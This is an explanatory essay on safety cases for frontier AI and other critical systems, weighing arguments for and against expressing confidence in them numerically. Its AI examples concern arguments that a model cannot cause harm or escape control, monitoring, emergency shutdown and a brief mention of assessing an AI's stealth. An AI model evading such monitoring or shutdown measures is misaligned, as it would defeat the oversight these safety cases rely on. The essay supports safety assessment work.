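# Numerical confidence in safety arguments for AI: the case for and the case against

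## What a safety argument is and what confidence in it means

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, usually for a regulator or customer who must decide whether the system may go into service. Engineers also call it an assurance case, particularly when it covers security or another property besides safety. Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case is not a proof, so its reader has to decide how strongly to believe it. Engineers call that degree of belief confidence, and they disagree about whether to express it as a number.

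### From prescriptive rules to safety cases

For much of industrial history, lawmakers improved safety by responding to individual accidents. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only mineshaft, and 204 miners suffocated. The law that followed required every seam to have at least two outlets. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives this as an early example of a prescriptive rule, which names a specific hazard and its remedy. Such rules can work well against the kind of accident that prompted them, but they do little to prevent new kinds. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) summarises two further faults that a British government committee found in the 1970s: prescription encouraged firms to comply without thinking, and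 rules took so long to make that many were out of date when they took effect.

That committee, chaired by Lord Robens, reported in 1972 and recommended that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods to the operator. The nuclear industry already worked somewhat in this way, having written safety cases for its plant designs since the Windscale accident in 1957. Legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Disasters then led other industries to adopt the practice. An accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988, after which Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade. That is encouraging,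 but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of the other changes the industry made after Piper Alpha.

The early documents were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for its emergency shutdown. The engineers had no good way to fit computers into a narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument for how the evidence met the safety goals. That argument could still be hard to find in the text. Three researchers who studied industrial safety cases in 1995 reported that they had always needed to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the reasoning. Because of this difficulty, engineers started to draw arguments as diagrams during the 1990s. Two notations from that period, Goal Structuring Notation and Claims Arguments Evidence,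 remain standard, and the AI example below uses the second.

Safety cases are appealing for AI because developers use different methods and the technology changes quickly, so a fixed list of required tests would soon be out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a version of this reason in 2024, when it announced a research programme on safety cases. It was also considering future models, because tests showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability are enough only while the model lacks it. After that, the developer needs some other argument. AISI noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included something like a safety case in their plans for more capable models, but acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for systems much more advanced than those of the time.

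Some safety engineers object to how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers mostly assess a finished model at the point of release, whereas a traditional safety case starts with the design and continues until the system retires. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because planes don't crash during tests.

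The idea has nonetheless come closer to being used in actual decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Others in the industry want deployment to depend on full safety cases. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control, and halt development if it could not. The decision would therefore depend heavily on what auditors count as convincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes the plan, partly because nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

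### The parts of an argument

The best-known worked example for AI is in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). It is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains as the developer arguing that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. The harm in this example is cyberattack.

The main statement to be shown, called the top claim, is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This is too broad to check directly, so the template divides it into subclaims, smaller statements that together support it. One subclaim covers conventional attacks and the other covers novel attacks, meaning new forms of AI-enabled attack that resemble nothing seen before. Engineers call this step decomposition. It works only if the subclaims together cover the whole claim, and a condition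 of this sort is called a side-claim. Here the side-claim is trivially true, because every attack is either conventional or novel. Side-claims are usually harder to show. For example, when a developer divides conventional attacks into a list of scenarios, the side-claim is that the list contains every scenario that matters.

Another common step, substitution, replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to measure. A developer who wants to show that a model is poor at finding vulnerabilities in real software might show that it fails a set of test exercises. The side-claim is then that the exercises and test conditions are representative of the real world. Writing down such conditions helps readers inspect the argument. The definition in the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates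 in safety arguments* (2026), includes "explicit assumptions" alongside claims and evidence.

The bottom level of the structure is evidence, which includes test results, expert opinions, independent reviews and occasionally a mathematical proof. For novel attacks, which a developer cannot test for in advance, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, revises the safety case after each new one to check whether the risk is still acceptable, and has an emergency procedure for taking the system offline if the case is failing. Feakins and colleagues criticise this part of the template because it attaches the evidence straight to the claim, without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

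Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had by then sketched what an argument there might look like. Their expansion is hypothetical, and they do not present it as a strong case. It is small enough to examine piece by piece, though, and it serves as the running example from here on. The central part consists of five statements:

- Claim: the maximum time to detect a novel type of attack and take the system offline is seven days.
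- Subclaim: detection takes one day.
- Subclaim: revision of the safety case takes five days.
- Subclaim: removal of the system takes one day.
- Side-claim: these activities follow one another in sequence, without delay between them.

The subclaims' time limits of one, five and one add up to the main claim's seven only because the side-claim rules out delays between the stages. Without it, if the monitoring team found an attack on Friday evening and nobody started revising the safety case until Monday, all three subclaims could be true and the main claim false. The side-claim makes the inference deductive, which means that if the subclaims and the side-claim are true, the main claim must be true.

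The seven-day limit matters because the same fragment also claims that a novel AI-enabled attack will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. The evidence is that no past novel attack has caused a loss of more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, and a side-claim extends this finding to attacks that use AI. A reader might well ask why attacks that use AI should do damage at the same pace as past attacks. Barrett and colleagues mention another weakness, which is that the fragment considers only monetary harm.

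Objections like these are called defeaters. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument may be wrong. In the running example, the evidence for the one-day removal is a successful test of the emergency procedure, with a side-claim that the test represents real conditions. The fragment includes a defeater here, which is evidence that staff will not follow the procedure under pressure. Goemans and colleagues had raised a similar worry about the original template, because developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

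Philosophers sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself. For the removal subclaim, this could be a record of a past removal that took three days. An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence. For example, the test log might be incomplete. An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence standing but shows that it gives little reason to believe the claim, as would be the case if the log were accurate but managers had announced the drill a week ahead.

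An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. A safety case can meet the second condition. Rushby recommends making every step between claims deductive, as in the seven-day example, so that all the uncertainty lies in the steps from the evidence to the lowest-level claims. Those steps are inductive because evidence such as a successful drill supports the claim that removal takes one day but doesn't guarantee it. The template nevertheless treats each claim as either established or not, which Goemans and colleagues list among its limitations. They suggest that giving each claim a probability might yield a more measured picture.

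### What confidence means

Discussions of probability in safety cases easily confuse three different quantities. The first is the risk a system poses, which is a fact about the system and its surroundings: roughly how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The second is a probability that the developer may write into the claim. The third, and the only one that is confidence, is how strongly the reader believes the claim is true, whether or not the claim contains a probability.

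Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster says that it will be sunny all day tomorrow. Past records show that one in twenty of these forecasts was wrong. If that record is a guide to the future, the forecaster could add, "I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% describes the forecasting process and the reasoning behind it, not the weather. Confidence in a safety case is meant to be the same sort of figure. The comparison makes safety cases look a little better than they are, because a forecaster can check thousands of earlier forecasts and the developer of a new AI system has no comparable record.

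The two kinds of probability can appear together. Suppose the running example had the weaker claim that the developer will take the system offline within seven days in at least nine novel attacks out of ten. The nine in ten is part of the claim. A reviewer who has studied the evidence might be 80% confident that the claim is true. For the reviewer, the probability of timely removal in the next attack is then at least 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. This minimum leaves out cases where the claim is false but removal still succeeds. Quoting only the 80% or the 90% would overstate the assurance. Barrett and colleagues express the general relationship as P_dss = f(P_c, P_conf), where belief that the deployed system will be safe (P_dss) depends on both the probability in the claim (P_c) and confidence in the argument for it (P_conf). They leave the function f open. A developer can trade the strength of the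 claim against confidence in the argument, since a bold claim such as "no cyber risk" is harder to believe than a modest one.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls a probability internal if it is part of the claim and external if it expresses belief in the claim. Safety arguments for some nuclear systems use internal probabilities. The top claim may state how often a safety device will fail when called upon, and the evidence and lower claims carry matching figures. In other industries, a developer can arrive at a probability indirectly by following a standard that defines how much rigour each level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues note that no such standard exists for frontier AI. The cyber template has no internal probability. Goemans and colleagues used the word "unacceptable" instead of a numerical limit because they think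 nobody can yet evaluate such limits reliably for frontier AI, so any number attached to their top claim would have to be external.

The two kinds of probability reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, an example Bloomfield and Rushby give. Epistemic uncertainty is about the world, such as whether the evidence for some property is really conclusive. In the running example, uncertainty about how long detection will take is aleatoric, because some attacks will take longer to detect than others however well anyone understands the monitoring system. Uncertainty about whether a drill shows what staff would do in a real emergency is epistemic. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a safety case could treat aleatoric uncertainty inside the claim and epistemic uncertainty outside it, though the two are not always easy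 to separate in practice.

An external probability is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something given what that person knows. It cannot be a frequency in the ordinary sense, because a particular aircraft program either contains a critical fault or does not, and there is no series of repetitions in which it contains one 5% of the time. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of aircraft, where being 95% confident that a system is free of critical faults means believing there is a 5% chance it contains some. That 5% is the doubt, which is one minus the confidence. One traditional way to define the number is with a bet, in which someone who is 95% confident in a claim should be equally happy to bet on the claim or on drawing a white ball from a bag of 100 balls, 95 of them white.

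Two competent reviewers can read the same evidence and arrive at different numbers without either miscalculating. The numbers are subjective, but they need not be arbitrary. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to reach them by consensus and rational methods, and to combine them with any available measurements, such as a long run of tests without a failure.

The dispute is over whether to produce such numbers for safety arguments and how to use them. Bloomfield and Rushby would calculate confidence as a probability once reviewers are satisfied that the argument is logically sound. Graydon and Holloway argue that the techniques for this need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to field a critical system. Other engineers would judge confidence through structured reasoning without probabilities. For instance, they might search for defeaters and record how many they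 have resolved, using the "x out of y" notation that *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes.

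## The case for stating confidence as a number

Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of serious harm is one in a million. That figure holds only if the argument behind it is correct. If the argument is wrong, the chance of harm could be much higher, and whoever decides to use the system accepts that possibility too. Supporters of numerical confidence therefore count doubt about the argument as part of the risk, and to add that doubt to a numerical risk, someone has to give it a number.

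### Adding doubt to the risk

The calculation needs only one rule of probability. Either the argument is correct or it isn't, so the overall chance of harm is the chance in each of those situations, weighted by how likely the situation is. Bloomfield and Rushby write this as:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok

P_ok is the probability that the argument is correct, which is the reader's confidence in it. R_ok is the risk if the argument is correct, and R_not-ok is the risk if it is not.

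Suppose a reader is 99% confident in the one-in-a-million argument and thinks the risk would be one in a hundred if the argument were wrong. Among a million systems with safety cases of this quality, the argument would be correct for 990,000, and about one of these would cause harm. It would be wrong for the other 10,000, and about a hundred of these would cause harm. The overall risk is therefore about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the systems with a faulty argument.

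This affects what the developer should do next. Making the system ten times safer, so that R_ok falls to one in ten million, would reduce the overall risk by less than 1%, while halving the doubt about the argument would reduce it by almost half.

Barrett and colleagues left open how to combine the probability in a claim with confidence in the argument for it, and this formula is one way to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby call the method "chain of confidence" reasoning and cite a 2018 International Atomic Energy Agency report on nuclear plant software, *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

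R_not-ok is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate. A system may still be safe if the argument for its safety is faulty, but the developer loses the reason for believing the low figure. The developer then needs another basis for judging the risk, and often has none. One option is to assume the worst case.

### The worst case

Engineers worked out the worst case partly because of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor that went through licensing in the early 1990s. According to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), the plant's safety case originally required that the emergency protection software fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Nuclear experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that one failure in 1,000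 would be acceptable, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing later supported it.

During the licensing, however, nobody had stated how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulators needed to be. It was also unclear whether the safety case for the whole plant should treat a figure of one in 1,000 as true if an assessor was 99% sure of it, and how to account for the remaining 1% of doubt.

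Bishop and colleagues had seen engineers follow a rule of thumb, which was to justify a much stronger claim than the plant needed and then treat the weaker claim as certain. For example, an engineer who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below one in 100,000 might feel entitled to be certain that it is below one in 1,000.

The formula for overall risk shows when this is legitimate. Suppose an expert believes that the failure probability is below y, with doubt x. If the expert is right, the failure probability is at most y. If the expert is wrong, the worst possibility is that the system fails every time, so R_not-ok is 1. The overall probability of failure is then at most:

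(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derived this result by finding the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with the one claim the expert was willing to make. The result is appealing because the expert doesn't have to state any other beliefs. The engineers can use it in the calculation for the whole plant, knowing that it errs on the side of caution.

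Under this formula, the rule-of-thumb example fails. With 1% doubt, the overall failure probability is about one in 100, however strong the claim, which is ten times worse than the one in 1,000 the engineer wanted. An expert who claims one in 10,000 would need to be 99.91% confident in that claim before treating one in 1,000 as certain. A requirement of one in 100,000 needs confidence above 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a real expert would ever express so much confidence, or be believed if they did.

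Bishop and colleagues concede that the formula is too conservative to be useful when it rests only on the expert's initial belief. It becomes much less conservative once the system has passed some tests. The table gives their worst-case failure probabilities for an expert who starts out 99% confident that the true probability is below 0.0005. In the last column, the expert also thinks there is a 10% chance that the system has no faults.

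| Demands handled without failure | Worst-case failure probability | With a 10% belief in no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0104 |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00080 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00052 |
| 100 | 0.00054 | 0.00048 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00042 |

The figure improves quickly because a single success rules out a system that fails every time, the possibility that made the first figure so bad. The figure in the middle column never drops below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes, because the expert has not said how likely any smaller value is. These results assume that the tests represent real use and that the testers notice every failure.

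The method makes a cautious assumption about how bad things could be if the claim is false, but it accepts the expert's stated doubt without adjustment. If experts who report 1% doubt are wrong 5% of the time, the "worst case" is too optimistic. Bloomfield and colleagues also mention a less severe version for an expert who is sure the claim is off by no more than a factor of 100. With a claim of one in 10,000 and 1% doubt, the failure probability is then about one in 5,000 instead of one in 100. They warn that this version is harder to defend because the expert must also justify the factor of 100.

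### Improbable catastrophes

The same reasoning has larger consequences when the claimed risk is extremely small. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies it to catastrophes that could kill a billion people or more. In its example, a scientific report puts the probability of such a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

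Ord and colleagues defend one in a thousand as a plausible rate of flawed arguments by citing how often journals retract papers. The rate in a large biomedical database was about six in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested it would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The true rate of serious flaws should be higher still, because unnoticed mistakes don't lead to retractions. Retractions in biomedicine are only a loose guide to safety arguments, however, and they acknowledge that error rates probably differ between fields.

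Their main example is closer to a safety case. Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, they assessed whether its collisions could produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere in it.

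The wider argument for the collider's safety did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Five years after the collider began running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode therefore supports only half of the argument. Experts had relied on a flawed safety report without noticing, but the flaw didn't mean the collider was dangerous.

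Ord and colleagues' correction matters most when the claimed risk is close to zero, because nearly every other value the risk could have is higher. Safety cases for critical systems usually make claims of this kind. Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could lower an ordinary risk as easily as raise it, but the correction makes almost no difference to such risks. It might change a risk of 10% to 10.001%.

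Doubt about an argument never disappears completely, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. A 2008 assessment of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes relied on three arguments. The first was that such black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, known physics implied that they would also keep their electric charge, in which case natural collisions would already have shown whether they were harmless. If both arguments failed, the age of certain stars limited how fast a black hole could consume the Earth. Safety engineers do something similar when they support one claim with several separate "legs" of argument.

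*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) has since applied this point to courts, using the example of a physicist who said that the probability of a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge learns little from a number that small, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is so much larger.

Ord and colleagues accept the objection that nobody knows accurate values to put into the formula, but think that even crude estimates can show that a very low risk figure isn't believable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the risk of catastrophe from AI, defends rough numbers on the ground that decision-makers can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice. It points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. This is a good reply to people who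 want to wait for better data, but it is less effective against those who would make the decision now by careful reasoning without numbers.

### Grading effort and knowing when to stop

The remaining arguments for numbers are practical. Developers have limited time and money, and industries with established safety standards ask for more work on the parts that could do the most harm. DO-178C, the standard for commercial aircraft software, has levels from A, the most critical, to E. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has four levels from D, the most critical, to A. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, has safety integrity levels (SILs) from 4 down to 1. For a system that rarely has to act, SIL 2 means a probability between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of failing when needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

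Bloomfield and Rushby want every argument to be logically sound, including those for low-risk items. They would save money on these items by accepting weaker evidence or less rigour, and a numerical estimate of confidence helps a developer justify how far to lower the standard. Without one, the developer can say that an item received less testing, but not how much less confidence people should have in the claim about it.

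A level can also hide a lot of doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues show this with an assessor who thinks the most likely failure probability of a system is 0.003, near the middle of SIL 2. The true value can't be below zero but could be far higher than 0.003, so uncertainty raises the average. In their model, once the assessor is less than about 67% confident that the system meets SIL 2, the average failure probability is high enough to put the system in SIL 1. Risk depends on this average, which is the assessor's overall probability that the system will fail the next time it is needed. This supports safety assessors' existing habit of rating a system one level lower than the evidence suggests when they are unsure. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a reduction of two levels might be appropriate for claims that rest mainly on expert judgement and on having followed a good process.

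Stating confidence as a number can also help a developer decide when to stop testing. To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, a tester needs to see it handle 4,602 representative demands without a failure. For a limit of once in 10,000, the tester needs about 46,000. The developer can then decide whether the stronger claim is worth the extra tests.

If tests reduce doubt about a system, the formula for overall risk shows that they also reduce the risk that the decision-maker has to accept. This work is therefore worthwhile, even though most of it doesn't change the system and it can look like a waste of money to anyone who thinks of safety only as a property of the system. British regulation has long required that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable". After Sizewell B, members of a government study group proposed that confidence in safety claims should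 likewise be as high as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not formally adopted this proposal by 2011, although by then their principles for nuclear plants did require independent work to build confidence.

Barrett and colleagues wanted a number partly because AI developers have no standard for how much work is enough. They accept that a number would help less with the most critical systems, because developers should put maximum effort into those anyway. They were writing in early 2025 about models they placed towards the lower end of the scale of criticality. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so this benefit now applies to fewer of the most advanced ones.

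### Comparing arguments and exposing disagreement

A reviewer who checks only whether an argument is sound ends up with a yes or a no for each claim. Two claims may both pass even though the evidence for one is much stronger, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that logical assessment provides no way to describe the difference. In the running example, a developer could support the claim of removal within one day with another staff drill or with an automatic mechanism for taking the system offline. Either might lead to a sound argument, so to choose between them the developer has to compare how much doubt each would leave and how much each would cost.

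A comparison like this doesn't need perfectly accurate numbers. If a reviewer is too optimistic by about the same amount in both cases, the ranking can still be right. It goes wrong when the errors differ, as they might if the reviewer has watched dozens of staff drills but never seen an automatic shutdown fail. Barrett and colleagues hoped to use numbers to compare whole types of argument, where unequal errors are more likely because the evidence has less in common.

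Numbers can also reveal disagreement that a shared phrase would hide, since people mean different things by words such as "likely". Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety function in a nuclear system after a presentation, again after receiving extra information, and finally after a group discussion. Three doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it met SIL 2 or better, yet their beliefs implied an average failure probability of 0.01, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 1.

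If the experts had reported only that most of them rated the system SIL 2, a regulator would not have learned how serious the three objections were, or that the majority's own doubts nearly put the system in a lower level. Averaging the 12 answers into a single figure would have hidden the same information. The experiment doesn't show which group was right, and 12 people are too few to show how common such splits are.

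### Whether the number should decide

Two proposals rest on these arguments. In the strong version, the number helps determine whether a system goes into service. The developer calculates the overall risk or confidence, which must meet a required level. In the weak version, people use the number only to examine an argument they have already judged sound, and they make the decision on other grounds.

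The earlier work on nuclear software comes closest to the strong version. Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 2007 that quantifying confidence is "necessary for proper assessment of risk". Bishop and colleagues wanted a number that engineers could put directly into the safety case for a whole plant, which had to meet a numerical requirement. Under their approach, a system could fail to qualify because of the number, though neither group proposed that a regulator should consider only the number.

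Barrett and colleagues first asked how a developer could determine numerically that confidence was high enough to deploy an AI system. They backed away from that question after trying to answer it for the seven-day example, where an overall confidence of 95% would have required about 99.3% confidence in each of seven inputs. They still recommend assessing confidence, mainly because the process improves the safety case and the results allow comparisons.

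Bloomfield and Rushby hold the weak version. In Assurance 2.0, their method for building and assessing safety cases, reviewers first check the logic and the evidence, then search for defeaters, and only then assign probabilities. A claim with very weak support should fail before anyone can average it with stronger ones. The summary of their report published in March 2026 keeps this order and describes the numbers as an additional tool.

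Bloomfield, who co-wrote both earlier papers, put the weak version most plainly in a 2024 talk about deployment decisions, *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*. According to the talk, the purpose of the probabilities is to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict" (Bloomfield, 2024). The verdict is a written statement in which the evaluator judges the system safe or unsafe and explains why that judgement is sound. Bloomfield also warned against reducing the decision to one dimension and against bargaining over the figure.

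A recent AI example follows the same order. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case called RobotCorp, but gives no confidence figures because the case is too immature and some of the evidence doesn't exist yet. An earlier study had weighed the existing evidence for one part of the case and found that it only weakly supported the claim that the AI lacks the stealth of the best humans. This exposed a problem without a confidence figure for the whole case.

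The weak version is easier to defend, but it loses some of the appeal of using numbers, because the formula for overall risk needs an actual value for confidence and a ranking of arguments from weaker to stronger can't provide one. Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier cautioned, according to Barrett and colleagues, that the absolute values have little significance, but they still include the formula among the uses of their method.

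A more limited use of the formula avoids most of this difficulty. A reviewer can use it to calculate how small the doubt would have to be for the claimed risk to be believable. If a wrong argument would leave a risk of one in a hundred, doubt has to be below one in ten thousand to add less than one in a million to the total. A reviewer who is much less sure than that can reject a one-in-a-million claim without settling whether confidence is 95% or 99%. Approving the claim on the same basis would be much harder, because the reviewer would have to show that the doubt is that small.

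## The case against relying on confidence numbers

A reviewer who wants to show that doubt about an argument is small needs a way to measure it. Researchers have proposed methods for this since the 1990s. In 2016 two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, looked for evidence that the methods give trustworthy results and found very little. They published a journal version of their report in 2017, and researchers who propose new methods still test them against its examples.

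### The NASA study

Graydon and Holloway collected 12 techniques from 15 papers by searching the web and research databases, following references and checking the work of selected researchers. They didn't sample the literature systematically, but they didn't need to, because they were trying to find as many proposals as possible and judge each one separately, not estimate what share of all techniques work.

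Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks, in which software calculates probabilities from a graph of uncertain statements and their dependencies. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related theories, which separate disbelief from lack of evidence. An assessor who knows nothing about the emergency drill in the running example can then say so instead of giving it a 50% chance. The remaining technique takes a weighted average of ratings on a five-point scale.

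For most of the 12 techniques, the inventors suggested that the results would help someone decide whether a system was safe enough to use. They usually supported this with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Because one example can't show that a technique is right in most cases, Graydon and Holloway looked for counterexamples, any one of which could cast doubt on a technique. They first tried to reproduce each paper's example, then changed it in ways that should have an obvious effect on confidence, or no effect. They kept the original weights and formulas wherever they could, so that nobody could dismiss a strange result as a misuse of the technique.

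The examples were harder to reproduce than they should have been. In one case, the researchers' results differed from the published ones, apparently because the technique's inventors had used a figure from another version of the example. In another, the researchers had to find missing settings by trial and error. A third technique relied on unpublished functions, and they could check it only because its inventors gave them access to the software. A regulator trying to verify a developer's confidence figure could easily run into the same problems.

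Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the 12 techniques, including cases where strong evidence about most hazards hid a lack of evidence about another. They found none for the other three, but two of those papers had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third paper's example was a poor basis for realistic variants.

They conclude only that these techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as even part of the basis for deciding whether to put a critical system into service. They do not say that the underlying probability theories are wrong, since a correct theory can still give a bad answer when someone uses it to represent an argument badly. They also accept that the techniques might have value that nobody had yet demonstrated. The 12 techniques do not include the worst-case calculation that Bishop and colleagues developed after Sizewell B,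 which does not try to calculate confidence through a whole argument.

### Who has to prove what

Graydon and Holloway place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a technique. This seems right for decisions about critical systems, because other people will bear the consequences if the calculation is wrong.

Several inventors of these methods tried to justify them mathematically. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) notes that its calculation obeys certain axioms. One is that if an assessor gives every factor the same grade, the overall result must also be that grade. This is sensible, but formulas that give quite different answers can satisfy it, including one that simply takes the weaker of two grades each time. The axioms rule out some bad formulas but don't show which of the remaining ones is accurate.

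Another defence of confidence numbers is that a fixed procedure for producing them is more systematic than unaided judgement. Such a procedure may well be more reproducible, but Graydon and Holloway point out that one which always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly reproducible and provide no information. They also argue that review without numbers can be systematic, because engineers have step-by-step methods for it.

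Graydon and Holloway argue that a number may be worse than a verbal judgement of equally unknown quality, because readers are more inclined to trust it. This is their answer to supporters who might say that somebody has to make the decision anyway and an imperfect number is better than none. The worry isn't confined to opponents of probability. Graydon and Holloway take the phrase "superficially plausible nonsense" from Bev Littlewood, who later co-wrote the 2007 paper on worst-case beliefs, and Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that badly founded numbers have done harm. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic.

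Dismissing *Challenger* as a misuse of numbers only helps if a reviewer has a reliable way to find the flaws in a particular assessment. Andrew Rae, Rob Alexander and John McDermid considered this kind of defence, which distinguishes good assessments from misused ones, in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (2014). Their paper was about quantitative risk assessment, the wider practice of calculating how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. They argued that there was too little evidence that the practice is fit for purpose.

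People who don't use numbers also bear a burden of proof, however. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* raises similar doubts about rewriting safety arguments in formal logic, which may have no benefit or too little to justify the cost. The NASA study didn't compare the 12 techniques with reviews that use no numbers, so it can't show that such reviews are more accurate. The study gives a regulator a good reason not to base approval of a system on a calculated figure. It gives an engineer a weaker reason not to use the same figure to decide which part of an argument to examine next, since a mistake there would mostly waste time.

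### Inputs, thresholds and effort

Even a perfect formula needs accurate inputs. Industries have collected data on how often certain components fail, but Graydon and Holloway found nothing similar for how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim. For example, nobody has data on how often the claim "removal takes one day" turns out to be true after one successful drill. The formulas' inventors mostly proposed asking experts instead, without substantial evidence that the experts' figures would be accurate.

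Experts also have to choose weights for how much each part of an argument matters. In every example that gives weights for a list of hazards, the inventors made the weights equal. This would make sense only if every hazard affected safety equally, but hazards usually differ in how likely they are to cause an accident and in how bad the accident would be. The papers offered no other guidance on choosing weights.

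Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a related objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that probabilistic risk analysis deals best with component failures and tends to leave out design errors and management decisions, which are also important causes of accidents. In the running example, a developer could probably estimate how often the shutdown software fails, but it would be much harder to estimate how likely managers are to hesitate before using it. A calculation that included only the software would make the developer look better prepared than it is.

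It may also be unclear what the experts' figures measure. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, complain that none of the 12 techniques defines what it means for a claim to be true or for a conclusion to follow from its premises. Suppose two experts are each 90% confident that "detection takes one day". One means that it takes a day on average, and the other means that it never takes more than a day. The second claim is much stronger, but the calculation would treat the two answers as identical.

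A decision-maker who has a confidence figure still needs to know whether it is high enough to act on. If a developer has 80% confidence in the seven-day claim, that could be far too little to deploy the model, barely enough, or plenty. Graydon and Holloway found that few of the papers explained how to turn a figure into a decision. Ayoub and colleagues came closest. They rejected one argument because uncertainty was "very high relative to" belief, but didn't say how high was too high. Without such an explanation, a technique is hard to test as well as hard to use, because nobody can say which results would count as mistakes.

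The formula for overall risk could supply a rule only if 99% confidence means being wrong about one time in a hundred. The formula can't use a label such as "high confidence" as an input.

Finally, these techniques require a lot of work. A technique by Zhao and colleagues needs nine probabilities for every reasoning step, plus a table showing how the conclusion depends on its premises. An argument with 1,000 steps would need 9,000 probabilities, and somebody would have to estimate and defend each one. The technique by Nair and colleagues adds a separate supporting argument with at least 51 elements for each use of a piece of evidence. A large safety case may cite evidence thousands of times, and none of the papers included a trial showing that the technique was practical at that size.

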